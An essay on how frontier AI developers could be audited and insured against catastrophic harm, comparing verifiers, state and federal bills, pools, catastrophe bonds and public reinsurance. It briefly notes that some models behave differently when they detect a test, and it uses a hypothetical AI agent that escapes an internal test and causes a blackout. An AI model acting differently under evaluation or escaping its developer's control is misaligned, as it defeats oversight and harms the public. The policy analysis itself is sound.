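External evaluators such as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute test frontier models, often in the weeks before release. They learn far more if the developer also lets them switch off the model's filters, read training records and question staff than if they can only send prompts. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it could read the model's reasoning as well as its answers, but OpenAI reviewed the report before publication.

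An audit examines the company more than the model. The auditor reads records and interviews staff to see whether the developer has done what it promised in its published safety framework. If the developer promised a week of testing before each release, the auditor can confirm that the tests lasted a week, but the developer passes even if a week was too short.

Continuous monitoring would give an insurer a stream of data instead of an annual visit. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, the data might include error rates, signs that a model's behaviour is drifting, records of when people overrode the system, and logs of every update. The firm expects some insurers to treat monitoring as cyber insurers treat multi-factor authentication, and to give companies without it a higher deductible or a lower coverage limit, or refuse to insure them.

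The article also warns of new disputes. If the logs have a gap on the day of an accident, the insurer may blame the policyholder. If they show that an alarm went unanswered for weeks, the insurer may argue that the company hid a known problem. But an insurer that received the same alarm and did nothing would find it harder to refuse the claim, so insurers may prefer to see less data. A policy should therefore specify who must respond to an alarm and how quickly.

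### What an inspection can miss

Researchers have found that some models behave differently when they detect a test, so good behaviour during an evaluation may not continue afterwards.

Even if a model always behaves the same way, it is easier to show that it has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one, because a single success proves the ability. Suppose evaluators make 3,000 attempts to get instructions for a weapon past a model's filters, and all of them fail. The evaluators can then be 95% confident that the success rate is below 0.1%. If criminals make 100,000 attempts a year, up to 100 could still succeed, and more if the criminals use better methods than the evaluators did.

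A developer also uses its models internally, sometimes for months before releasing them, and an inspector who sees only the released product will miss this. Internal use matters to a liability insurer because an agent that escapes from an internal project can damage another company, as a released one can. The insurer would need access to the developer's own systems, or at least a list of the models running on them and what each is allowed to do.

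Developers also employ most of the people who understand the newest systems. These employees know which tests a model barely passed and which teams tend to cut corners. An insurer can hire former employees, but it then depends on people who may judge their old colleagues leniently or hope to work with them again. The field is small; for example, one of AIUC's founders used to work at Anthropic, and another sits on METR's board.

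### The laws on independent verifiers

Several governments want independent verification organisations (IVOs) to do this checking. These are private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess the risks of AI systems. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the idea, argues that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology. Under its proposal, IVOs could compete and improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work proves unreliable.

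California adopted a voluntary version when SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Weil had written in July that the bill had failed. The bill changed a good deal before it became law. Weil described a version that would have shielded approved developers from lawsuits, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a January draft that created a state commission.

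The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), omits both the shield and the commission. An existing state agency will designate the IVOs, and no developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A favourable audit could therefore help a developer in court, and one that lists faults the developer never fixed could help the victims.

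A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, they must register with the state from 2029 and may not assess their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the same matters at the developer within the past 12 months. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which would help an insurer prove what safeguards a developer had in place before a loss.

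Illinois has gone further and made audits compulsory. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the state's AI safety law and to assess their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the threshold for a large developer at $500m of revenue in the preceding year. Much of the audit checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so it has the same weakness as the week of testing.

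A U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require the largest developers to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. The IVO could see unredacted records, question staff and examine models in internal use. It would report at least every six months. If it decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to report that within seven days. It would also have to describe any limits the developer had placed on its work.

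These rules address several weaknesses of a yearly audit, but the maximum penalty for refusing access, $1m a day for each violation, is small for companies of this size. In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could go further and suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Oddly, the bill also treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $5bn of expected benefits and $1bn of expected harm would pass, even if a $10m precaution could remove most of the harm. An insurer that based premiums on expected claims would still charge less if the developer took the precaution, at least to the extent that it reduced losses within the policy's limit.

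The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own audit rules, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets. The bill was still in committee in September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), and one of its sponsors hoped for a hearing in November. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

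In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company. OpenAI promised to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Later that month six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

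Evaluators embedded at an AI developer could see how it uses its models internally and notice changes within days, but they might grow too friendly with its staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits this risk among its resident inspectors at nuclear plants by moving them after at most seven years.

Both commitments are voluntary, and no court will enforce the accord. An insurer could give such promises some force by making them conditions of a policy, so that a developer that dismissed its evaluators would lose its cover. California may make similar checks compulsory. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations from November for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, though these are not yet law.

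### Who chooses the verifier, and who pays for a mistake?

| Verifier | Must the developer use one? | What the verifier judges | Who chooses and pays | What a wrong approval can cost the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois auditor | Yes, from 2028 | Compliance with the state's law | The developer | Its reputation and future work |
| California IVO | No | The risks of an AI system | Usually the developer | Its state designation |
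| FRONTIER Act IVO | Yes, if the bill passes | Whether safeguards against catastrophe are adequate | The developer | Its licence |
| Liability insurer | Only under a mandate | Expected claims | The developer chooses the insurer, and the insurer pays the inspector | Claims up to the limit |

Weil objects to letting developers choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks shopped among credit-rating agencies for favourable ratings, and the agencies competed by being lenient. He expects IVOs to compete in the same way. California's law and the FRONTIER Act's audit rules forbid payment that depends on the result, but a verifier that gives a client a failing result may still lose next year's contract.

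*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that supports his concern. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met pollution limits, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered. That question is relevant where the inspected party pays but cannot choose its inspector, as with American nuclear operators, which pay most of their regulator's budget.

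Governments could assign AI verifiers in the same way. Weil would instead make developers buy liability insurance and have the insurer assess them, either itself or through an evaluator it hires. An insurer that misjudges a developer pays for the mistake in claims, so it has a reason to keep monitoring the developer throughout the policy.

He finds a precedent in Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical goods and other products. It began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers who were paying for buildings burned down by faulty wiring. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a lamp are usually the ones it would hurt, so they look for UL's mark. But the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have dealt with the developer.

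The history of UL fits his argument but doesn't prove it, because local building codes and inspectors, as well as insurers' money, helped make UL's approval valuable. UL also had an easier task, since a lamp from a factory closely resembles the sample that UL tested, and UL's inspectors can visit the factory to check that the design hasn't changed.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, is a closer parallel. It rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Buyers might ignore this feature because it protects other people, but insurers pay when a car hits a pedestrian, so they have a reason to care about it.

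The main evidence against Weil's view comes from cyber insurance. Cyber insurers also had to pay claims when they misjudged a risk, yet most relied on questionnaires because they feared that stricter checks would lose them customers. An AI developer can likewise shop for a lenient insurer, much as it can shop for a lenient auditor. The prospect of paying claims deters an insurer from being lenient only if those claims would be frequent or large enough to outweigh the business it might lose.

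Suppose a careful developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $20bn accident and a careless one has a 3% chance. An insurer charges each of them $24m a year for a $300m policy, in line with the prices Trout reports. If it mistakes the careless developer for a careful one, its expected claims are $9m a year instead of $3m. The public's expected loss is $400m a year higher than it would be with a careful developer, so the insurer bears only 1.5% of the cost of its mistake.

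The insurer may not even want to correct the mistake. After $9m of expected claims and $4.8m of expenses, the careless developer still leaves it $10.2m a year for profit and the cost of capital. An insurer that demanded better safeguards might lose that money to a less demanding rival. If the premium were only $6m, the insurer would lose money on the careless developer and have good reason to inspect. High prices and low limits therefore both weaken Weil's argument, and the few insurers willing to cover frontier developers seem likely to offer both.

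Weil concedes that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, so he would keep some public oversight of those. He would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would let victims of a catastrophe sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct.

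The bill relies instead on the threat to revoke a licence. An IVO can lose its licence if a model it assessed turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer ignored. This gives the IVO a reason to report faults even when the client would rather it didn't. It may also lead the IVO to list every weakness it can think of, which protects its licence but doesn't show the developer or its insurer which weaknesses are likely to cause a loss.

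## How would the proposed insurance mandates for AI work?

No AI law in force in the United States or the European Union appears to require frontier developers to carry insurance against catastrophic harm. Proposals to require it differ mainly in who would pay for the harm and who would gain an incentive to prevent it.

The proposed mandates are easier to compare when applied to the same hypothetical accident. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's internal test, gets into the control systems of several power companies and leaves a large region without electricity for two weeks. The losses come to $60bn, and the courts hold the developer liable for the full amount.

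### Could a developer pay $60bn?

In 2025 Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay $20bn, roughly the most he thinks private insurance could cover, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Start-up developers such as Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $60bn, probably could not unless their backers gave them more money.

At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $20.28bn in cash and short-term investments, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, which was a third of what the blackout would cost. By the end of June 2026, it had more than twice what the blackout would cost, and Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that it hoped to raise roughly $100bn more by selling shares.

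The money could also disappear quickly. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800bn. Investors may be unwilling to help after an accident. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that some investors cut their valuation of the company from about $2tn to $1.5tn within a week of seeing some of its finances, even though nothing had gone wrong.

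A small developer might be able to pay $10bn before going bankrupt, and a large one $130bn. Only the small one would be judgment-proof against the blackout.

Trout attributes developers' neglect of catastrophic risks more to the race for market share, rivals' ability to copy safety research, and founders' overconfidence than to judgment-proofness. He expects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20bn or even $80bn in cash to cover a major accident.

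If he is right, insurance has the same problem, because a founder who ignores the risk of losing $80bn is unlikely to notice a $200m premium. Trout's partial answer, in his 2024 paper, is that the developers who get furthest ahead are likely to be those who most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them pay now for a cost they would otherwise dismiss. Even so, the insurer's conditions would probably affect a rich developer more than the premium would.

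### A compulsory pool or a mutual

Trout compares a bad mandate with a better one. The bad one would require many companies that develop or use AI to insure against all kinds of harm, with limits of about $100m, and would let insurers exclude catastrophes. He expects insurers to exclude them, set prices partly by guesswork and wait for claims to come in. The largest developers would use insurers they own, called captives, which have little reason to challenge their owners.

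His preferred mandate applies only to a few frontier developers and to catastrophes named in the law, such as a failure of critical infrastructure or a biological attack. The coverage limit is about $2bn or more, and the insurer may not exclude the named catastrophes. The insurer must have a strong financial rating and cannot be a captive, which is an insurer owned by the company it insures.

Few insurers would sell such a policy, so the government would have to help create an insurer that would. Trout proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurance companies form a compulsory pool if the developers refuse. He expects the mutual to be cheaper because it would return any surplus to its members. Developers could also lend it engineers who understand the newest models.

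After the blackout, the victims would receive $2bn from the insurer and $10bn from the small developer, leaving $48bn unpaid. If the yearly chance of the blackout is 1%, halving that chance cuts the insurer's expected claims by only $10m a year, but cuts society's expected losses by $300m a year.

A mutual with only five members can't spread the risk widely. To pay one full claim from its own funds, it would need about $400m from each member. But the members would then be paying for one another's accidents, which would give each some reason to care how the others run their tests.

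### The insurer as verifier

Weil proposes that insurers assess the developers. The government would mainly set the minimum cover for different circumstances and check that insurers are solvent and follow ordinary conduct rules. Weil doesn't name a minimum, but if it were $20bn, the small developer would pay $10bn after the blackout, its insurer would pay $20bn, and $30bn would go unpaid. The insurer would have ten times as much at stake as Trout's pool.

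According to Trout, Weil would prefer the policy to pay only after the developer has used up its own assets, so that all of those assets remain at risk. This works for the small developer. But the large developer's policy would start paying only at $130bn, so its insurer would owe nothing for the blackout and would have little reason to look for the fault that caused it. A law could avoid this by making the insurer pay a fixed share of every large loss. If that share were one-fifth, the large developer would pay $48bn for the blackout and its insurer $12bn, so both would gain from preventing it.

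### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer can't pay the full cost of a catastrophe, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. The idea comes from the American state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails, using money from the surviving insurers.

Each rival's share would depend on how risky that rival is. If the small developer has four rivals with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, they would pay $20bn, $15bn, $10bn and $5bn. The victims would receive the full $60bn if all the rivals could pay. They might not be able to, because such a disaster would probably reduce the value of every AI company at once.

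The rivals would have a strong interest in the small developer's safety. Halving its 1% chance of causing the blackout would save them a combined $250m a year. Friedman expects them to share safety tools, agree on common practices and audits, and perhaps form a mutual insurer. Since competition law might discourage such agreements, he suggests an explicit exemption.

He would estimate each developer's riskiness from figures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These figures are a better measure of the scale of a developer's work than of how careful it is. A developer that spent $100m on isolating its tests would still owe the same share. The formula would also need evidence about safeguards, which brings back the problem of verifying them.

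Friedman's simplest answer to moral hazard is to make rivals pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money. But he worries that this could destroy a company on the verge of an important safety discovery, or let a less careful company buy its assets. So he also considers a fixed threshold. If rivals paid everything above $5bn, the small developer would keep half its money. Friedman would require it to repay its rivals over time.

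### Selling the risk to investors

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly coupon. If a defined disaster happens, the investors' money goes towards the losses. Regulators could make a minimum amount of this cover a condition of a developer's licence.

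The article assumes that investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year and want four to six times that on top for taking an uncertain risk, which makes the coupon 10–14%. If five developers each pay about $10m a year, the $50m total would cover the coupons on $350m to $500m of bonds. According to the article, the market could grow to $3–5bn within years. After the blackout, even $500m of bonds would cover less than 1% of the loss.

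Each developer's coupon would also depend on an index of its safety practices, based on independent audits. With $100m of bonds, a developer that moved from the top of the coupon range to the bottom would save $4m a year, which is a weak incentive until the market grows much larger.

The choice of trigger involves a trade-off. A bond that pays only after a court award covers the right losses, but victims may wait years. One that pays when an AI system gains control of a specified amount of resources is much faster, but that event might do no serious harm. A third kind pays when AI losses across the industry pass a set total, which avoids arguments about whose model was at fault but weakens each developer's reason to be careful. The article suggests setting the money aside when a measurable failure occurs and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

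Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes don't usually bring down the stock market. An AI disaster probably would bring down at least technology shares. The article suggests that investors could also bet against those shares. It adds that if nobody bought bonds covering AI disasters at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers and regulators assume. But investors might refuse only because they couldn't estimate the risk.

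### The government as insurer

*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes three tiers of cover. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure rare disasters. If private insurers covered the first $2bn of losses from the blackout and the government reinsured the rest, taxpayers would pay $58bn. The pool would pay nothing, because the blackout is neither recurring nor small. Under the proposal, the government could change the conditions for joining the scheme as the technology changed.

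*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also calls for a public layer of coverage. It cites the Price-Anderson Act, which it says has earned the government a modest profit, but no accident has tested the upper layers of coverage under that Act.

The American terrorism insurance programme is a closer precedent for federal reinsurance. Congress created it in 2002 and extended it in 2019 to the end of 2027. Insurers must offer terrorism cover with many commercial policies, though most buyers may refuse it. If an attack qualifies and insured losses are large enough, each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its relevant premiums from the previous year. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that, within an overall limit of $100bn a year.

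The blackout would not qualify, because no terrorist caused it. But suppose a similar programme covered AI, and insurers with $50bn of relevant premiums owed the whole $60bn. They would pay the first $10bn and a fifth of the next $50bn, for a total of $20bn, and the government would pay the remaining $40bn. The terrorism programme charges insurers nothing in advance, although the government can recover money later through a surcharge on policyholders.

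Trout proposes that the government act as an insurer of last resort, covering disasters too large for private companies and charging each developer in advance according to its risk. Suppose the government took over the $48bn that his $2bn mandate leaves unpaid. If the chance of such a disaster were 1% a year, the small developer's annual fee would be $480m before expenses, and a precaution that halved the chance would save it $240m a year. None of the private schemes would reward the developer itself nearly as much.

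The fee would also work for a disaster so severe that nobody would be left to collect the money. In that case it would act only as a tax on creating the risk, and Trout would spend the revenue on safety and similar programmes. The fee would be hard to set because it depends on the government's estimate of the risk. If the government put the chance of disaster at 0.1%, the fee would fall to $48m and the reward for the same precaution to $24m. Trout suggests that prediction markets might help, but says they need considerable work first. Congress might also hold the fees down, as it did with flood insurance.

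### The same loss under each design

The table assumes that the small developer caused the blackout. The limits are the ones used above.

| Design | Developer pays | Insurers or investors pay | Rivals pay | Government pays | Unpaid | Who gains most from preventing the blackout, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate | $10bn | $0 | $0 | $0 | $50bn | Nobody |
| Compulsory pool | $10bn | $2bn | $0 | $0 | $48bn | The pool |
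| Insurer as verifier | $10bn | $20bn | $0 | $0 | $30bn | The insurer |
| Shared residual liability | $10bn | $0 | $50bn | $0 | $0 | Rival developers |
| Catastrophe bonds | $10bn | $0.5bn | $0 | $0 | $49.5bn | Investors |
| Three tiers | $0 | $2bn | $0 | $58bn | $0 | The government |
| Pool with a government insurer of last resort | $10bn | $2bn | $0 | $48bn | $0 | The developer, through its fee |

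If a mutual replaced the pool, the developer's rivals would pay most of the $2bn. Under the three tiers, the developer pays nothing because its insurance covers the whole loss. With a deductible, it would pay part of the loss itself.

If the large developer had caused the blackout, it could have paid the full $60bn without any mandate. Shared liability would not be needed, and the pool would pay only $2bn. Three tiers without a deductible would be worse than no mandate, because taxpayers would pay $58bn on behalf of a company that had the money.

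### Harms nobody could pay for

For larger disasters, Weil would use punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. His example is an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. Some participants suffer terrible side effects and sue. The court would make the responsible company compensate them and also pay punitive damages for the much larger catastrophe that the same fault could have caused.

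Let *H* be the harm from the catastrophe and *r* the number of near misses expected for each one. To make a company pay for the full risk, each near miss should cost it

*H* / *r*

If a catastrophe would do $10tn of harm and there are 1,000 near misses for each one, the award is $10bn. If there are only ten, the award is $1tn, which nobody could pay. Weil accepts this limit and says that approval before release might be necessary if near misses prove rare. Courts would also have to estimate *H* and *r*, and they have even less evidence for these than insurers do.

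American law creates two further difficulties. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards well above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the patients received $50m, a $10bn award would be 200 times their compensation. California and New York generally bar insurance for punitive damages, so an insurer there would have no money at stake in such awards.

### What lawmakers have proposed

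Some laws already require insurance for particular uses of AI. California, for example, makes companies that test driverless cars show that they could pay $5m in damages. The EU's AI Act requires the private bodies that certify some high-risk systems to carry liability insurance, but it doesn't require this of the systems' developers.

In October 2020, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI. Its draft capped compensation at €2m for death and injury and €1m for property damage and certain economic losses. Each cap limited the total paid to everyone harmed by one operation of a system. These limits might have been enough for an accident in which a delivery robot hit a pedestrian, but they would have covered almost none of the losses from a blackout.

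The Commission left compulsory insurance out of the AI Liability Directive it proposed in 2022, but planned to reconsider insurance five years after the directive took effect. The directive would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove what caused their injuries. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. A separate directive makes producers strictly liable for defective software, including AI, sold after 9 December 2026. It doesn't require insurance or cover the income a factory loses during a power cut.

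In the United States, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October 2026 that Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law. The main proposals concern testing and government powers:

- The FRONTIER Act would require audits by licensed verifiers. Weil says that adding insurance would take only an amendment.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to be able to shut their systems down, according to Benedetto and Lewis (2026), in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*.
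- Anthropic's draft bill would let a federal judge halt a model that posed an imminent risk of more than $1bn of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The summary in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists tests, safety plans, outside evaluators and incident reports, but no insurance.

Other proposals could strengthen the liability that a mandate depends on. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes talks about a duty to take reasonable precautions, though President Trump suggested he would not sign new rules. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that a House Democrat published a draft in October that would make it easier to sue AI developers.

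### Objections

Most of these schemes pay only if the developer is liable. Weil argues that under negligence law, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably owe nothing if someone got around its safeguards and used the model for a huge scam. The pool, the verifying insurer and the rivals would also owe nothing for the blackout if a court took the same view of it. Friedman acknowledges that his scheme would have little effect if courts rarely hold developers liable. Only a bond that paid out when a measured event occurred would avoid this problem.

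Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to the training of frontier models, as they do to blasting with dynamite. Trout also wants strict liability for catastrophes, but he would cap what the developer owes and make it the only party that victims can sue. He suggests that a cap far above $200bn would discourage AI development without making anyone more careful. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is compensation. Neither of the imaginary developers could pay $200bn, so the cap would matter more to whoever had to cover the rest.

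Insurers can be judgment-proof as well. An insurer with $5bn of capital can lose only $5bn on a $20bn policy. Trout's demand that insurers have a strong financial rating reduces this problem, and catastrophe bonds avoid it because investors pay before the accident. Only a government fee, punitive damages or direct regulation could make the developer take account of the risk of losses larger than any investor could pay.

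Another worry is that an insurer could stop a company from developing AI by refusing to cover it. Weil accepts this if the reason is the company's own practices. A developer that can't afford the premium for a dangerous project should change the project. But an insurer might also refuse because it has run out of capital, and a mutual might refuse because its members want to keep out a competitor. Trout's compulsory pool is meant to guarantee that cover is available, but if it had to accept everyone, it couldn't turn away a careless developer. A right of appeal to a regulator would help, but the regulator would then need the expertise that the mandate was supposed to make unnecessary.

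Premiums would also take up a larger share of smaller companies' revenue. Insurers suggested to Trout that smaller policies would cost 6–10% of the limit per year. At those rates, $2bn of cover would cost $120–200m a year, which is about 0.2–0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate but 24–40% for a company with $500m in revenue. Trout would limit the mandate to the very largest developers or let the required cover grow with a company's activity. He also thinks barring captives would help smaller companies, because the largest ones would have to join the same pool. However, lower requirements for small developers would leave more of their risk uninsured, and they are the most likely to be judgment-proof.

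Developers might move abroad. Weil replies that they would still be liable for harm in countries with strict rules, but admits that victims may struggle to collect if a developer has few assets there. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's court judgments. A government could also require insurance from any company that sells access to a frontier model in its market, wherever the company is based, but that would not stop a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights for anyone to download.

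A public backstop could make developers careless. Without insurance, halving the 1% chance of a blackout saves the small developer $50m a year in expected losses. Under the three tiers, the same reduction might save it only the $10m that its private insurer passes on. A deductible, a risk-based fee or a duty to repay the government would restore much of the incentive. Even without a backstop, some of the problem would remain, because the government would probably help people after a two-week blackout anyway, whereas promising that help in advance would at least let the government charge for it.

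Some critics fear that if private insurers supervise AI, governments will never learn to do it. Trout accepts the concern but argues that private and government supervision can work together. Insurers take private standards more seriously if they expect the government to step in when those standards fail, and governments can adopt the standards that work. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that governments could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps with hacking or weapons. This would work only if governments kept enough experts to run the tests.

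Insurers might also lobby against the strict liability the schemes need. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, and cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found little sign of insurers' influence. But those reforms affected many industries, and a single insurer that covered every frontier developer would have more reason to lobby about AI than most insurers had then.

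### Regulating directly instead

Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require reports and transparency than rely on liability and insurers. They expect insurers to respond to stricter liability by relying on lawyers and symbolic safeguards, as many did in cyber insurance. They praise California's 2025 law for making large developers report their risks and safeguards. They admit that regulators also struggle to know which safeguards to require, but argue that compulsory reports would at least provide the evidence for deciding.

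The California law caps penalties at $1m, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1bn of damage. A fine of that size would do little to deter a developer and would not cover the losses from a blackout. Schwarcz and Wolff's argument concerns whether insurers make AI safer, so it does not settle who should compensate victims.

*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, makes a stronger argument for regulation. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. Nobody can pay for the worst catastrophes, so the article calls for licences, independent tests and a public power to stop a dangerous system. It also asks for liability and financial backstops, which would still be useful for a loss of $60bn.

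A government could require incident reports first and add insurance once there was enough data to set prices. Trout would object to the delay, because he argues that insurers can wait for claims data when losses are small but tend to leave the market when a new risk is catastrophic. He says they began to model nuclear accidents and terrorism seriously only after governments pushed them into offering cover.
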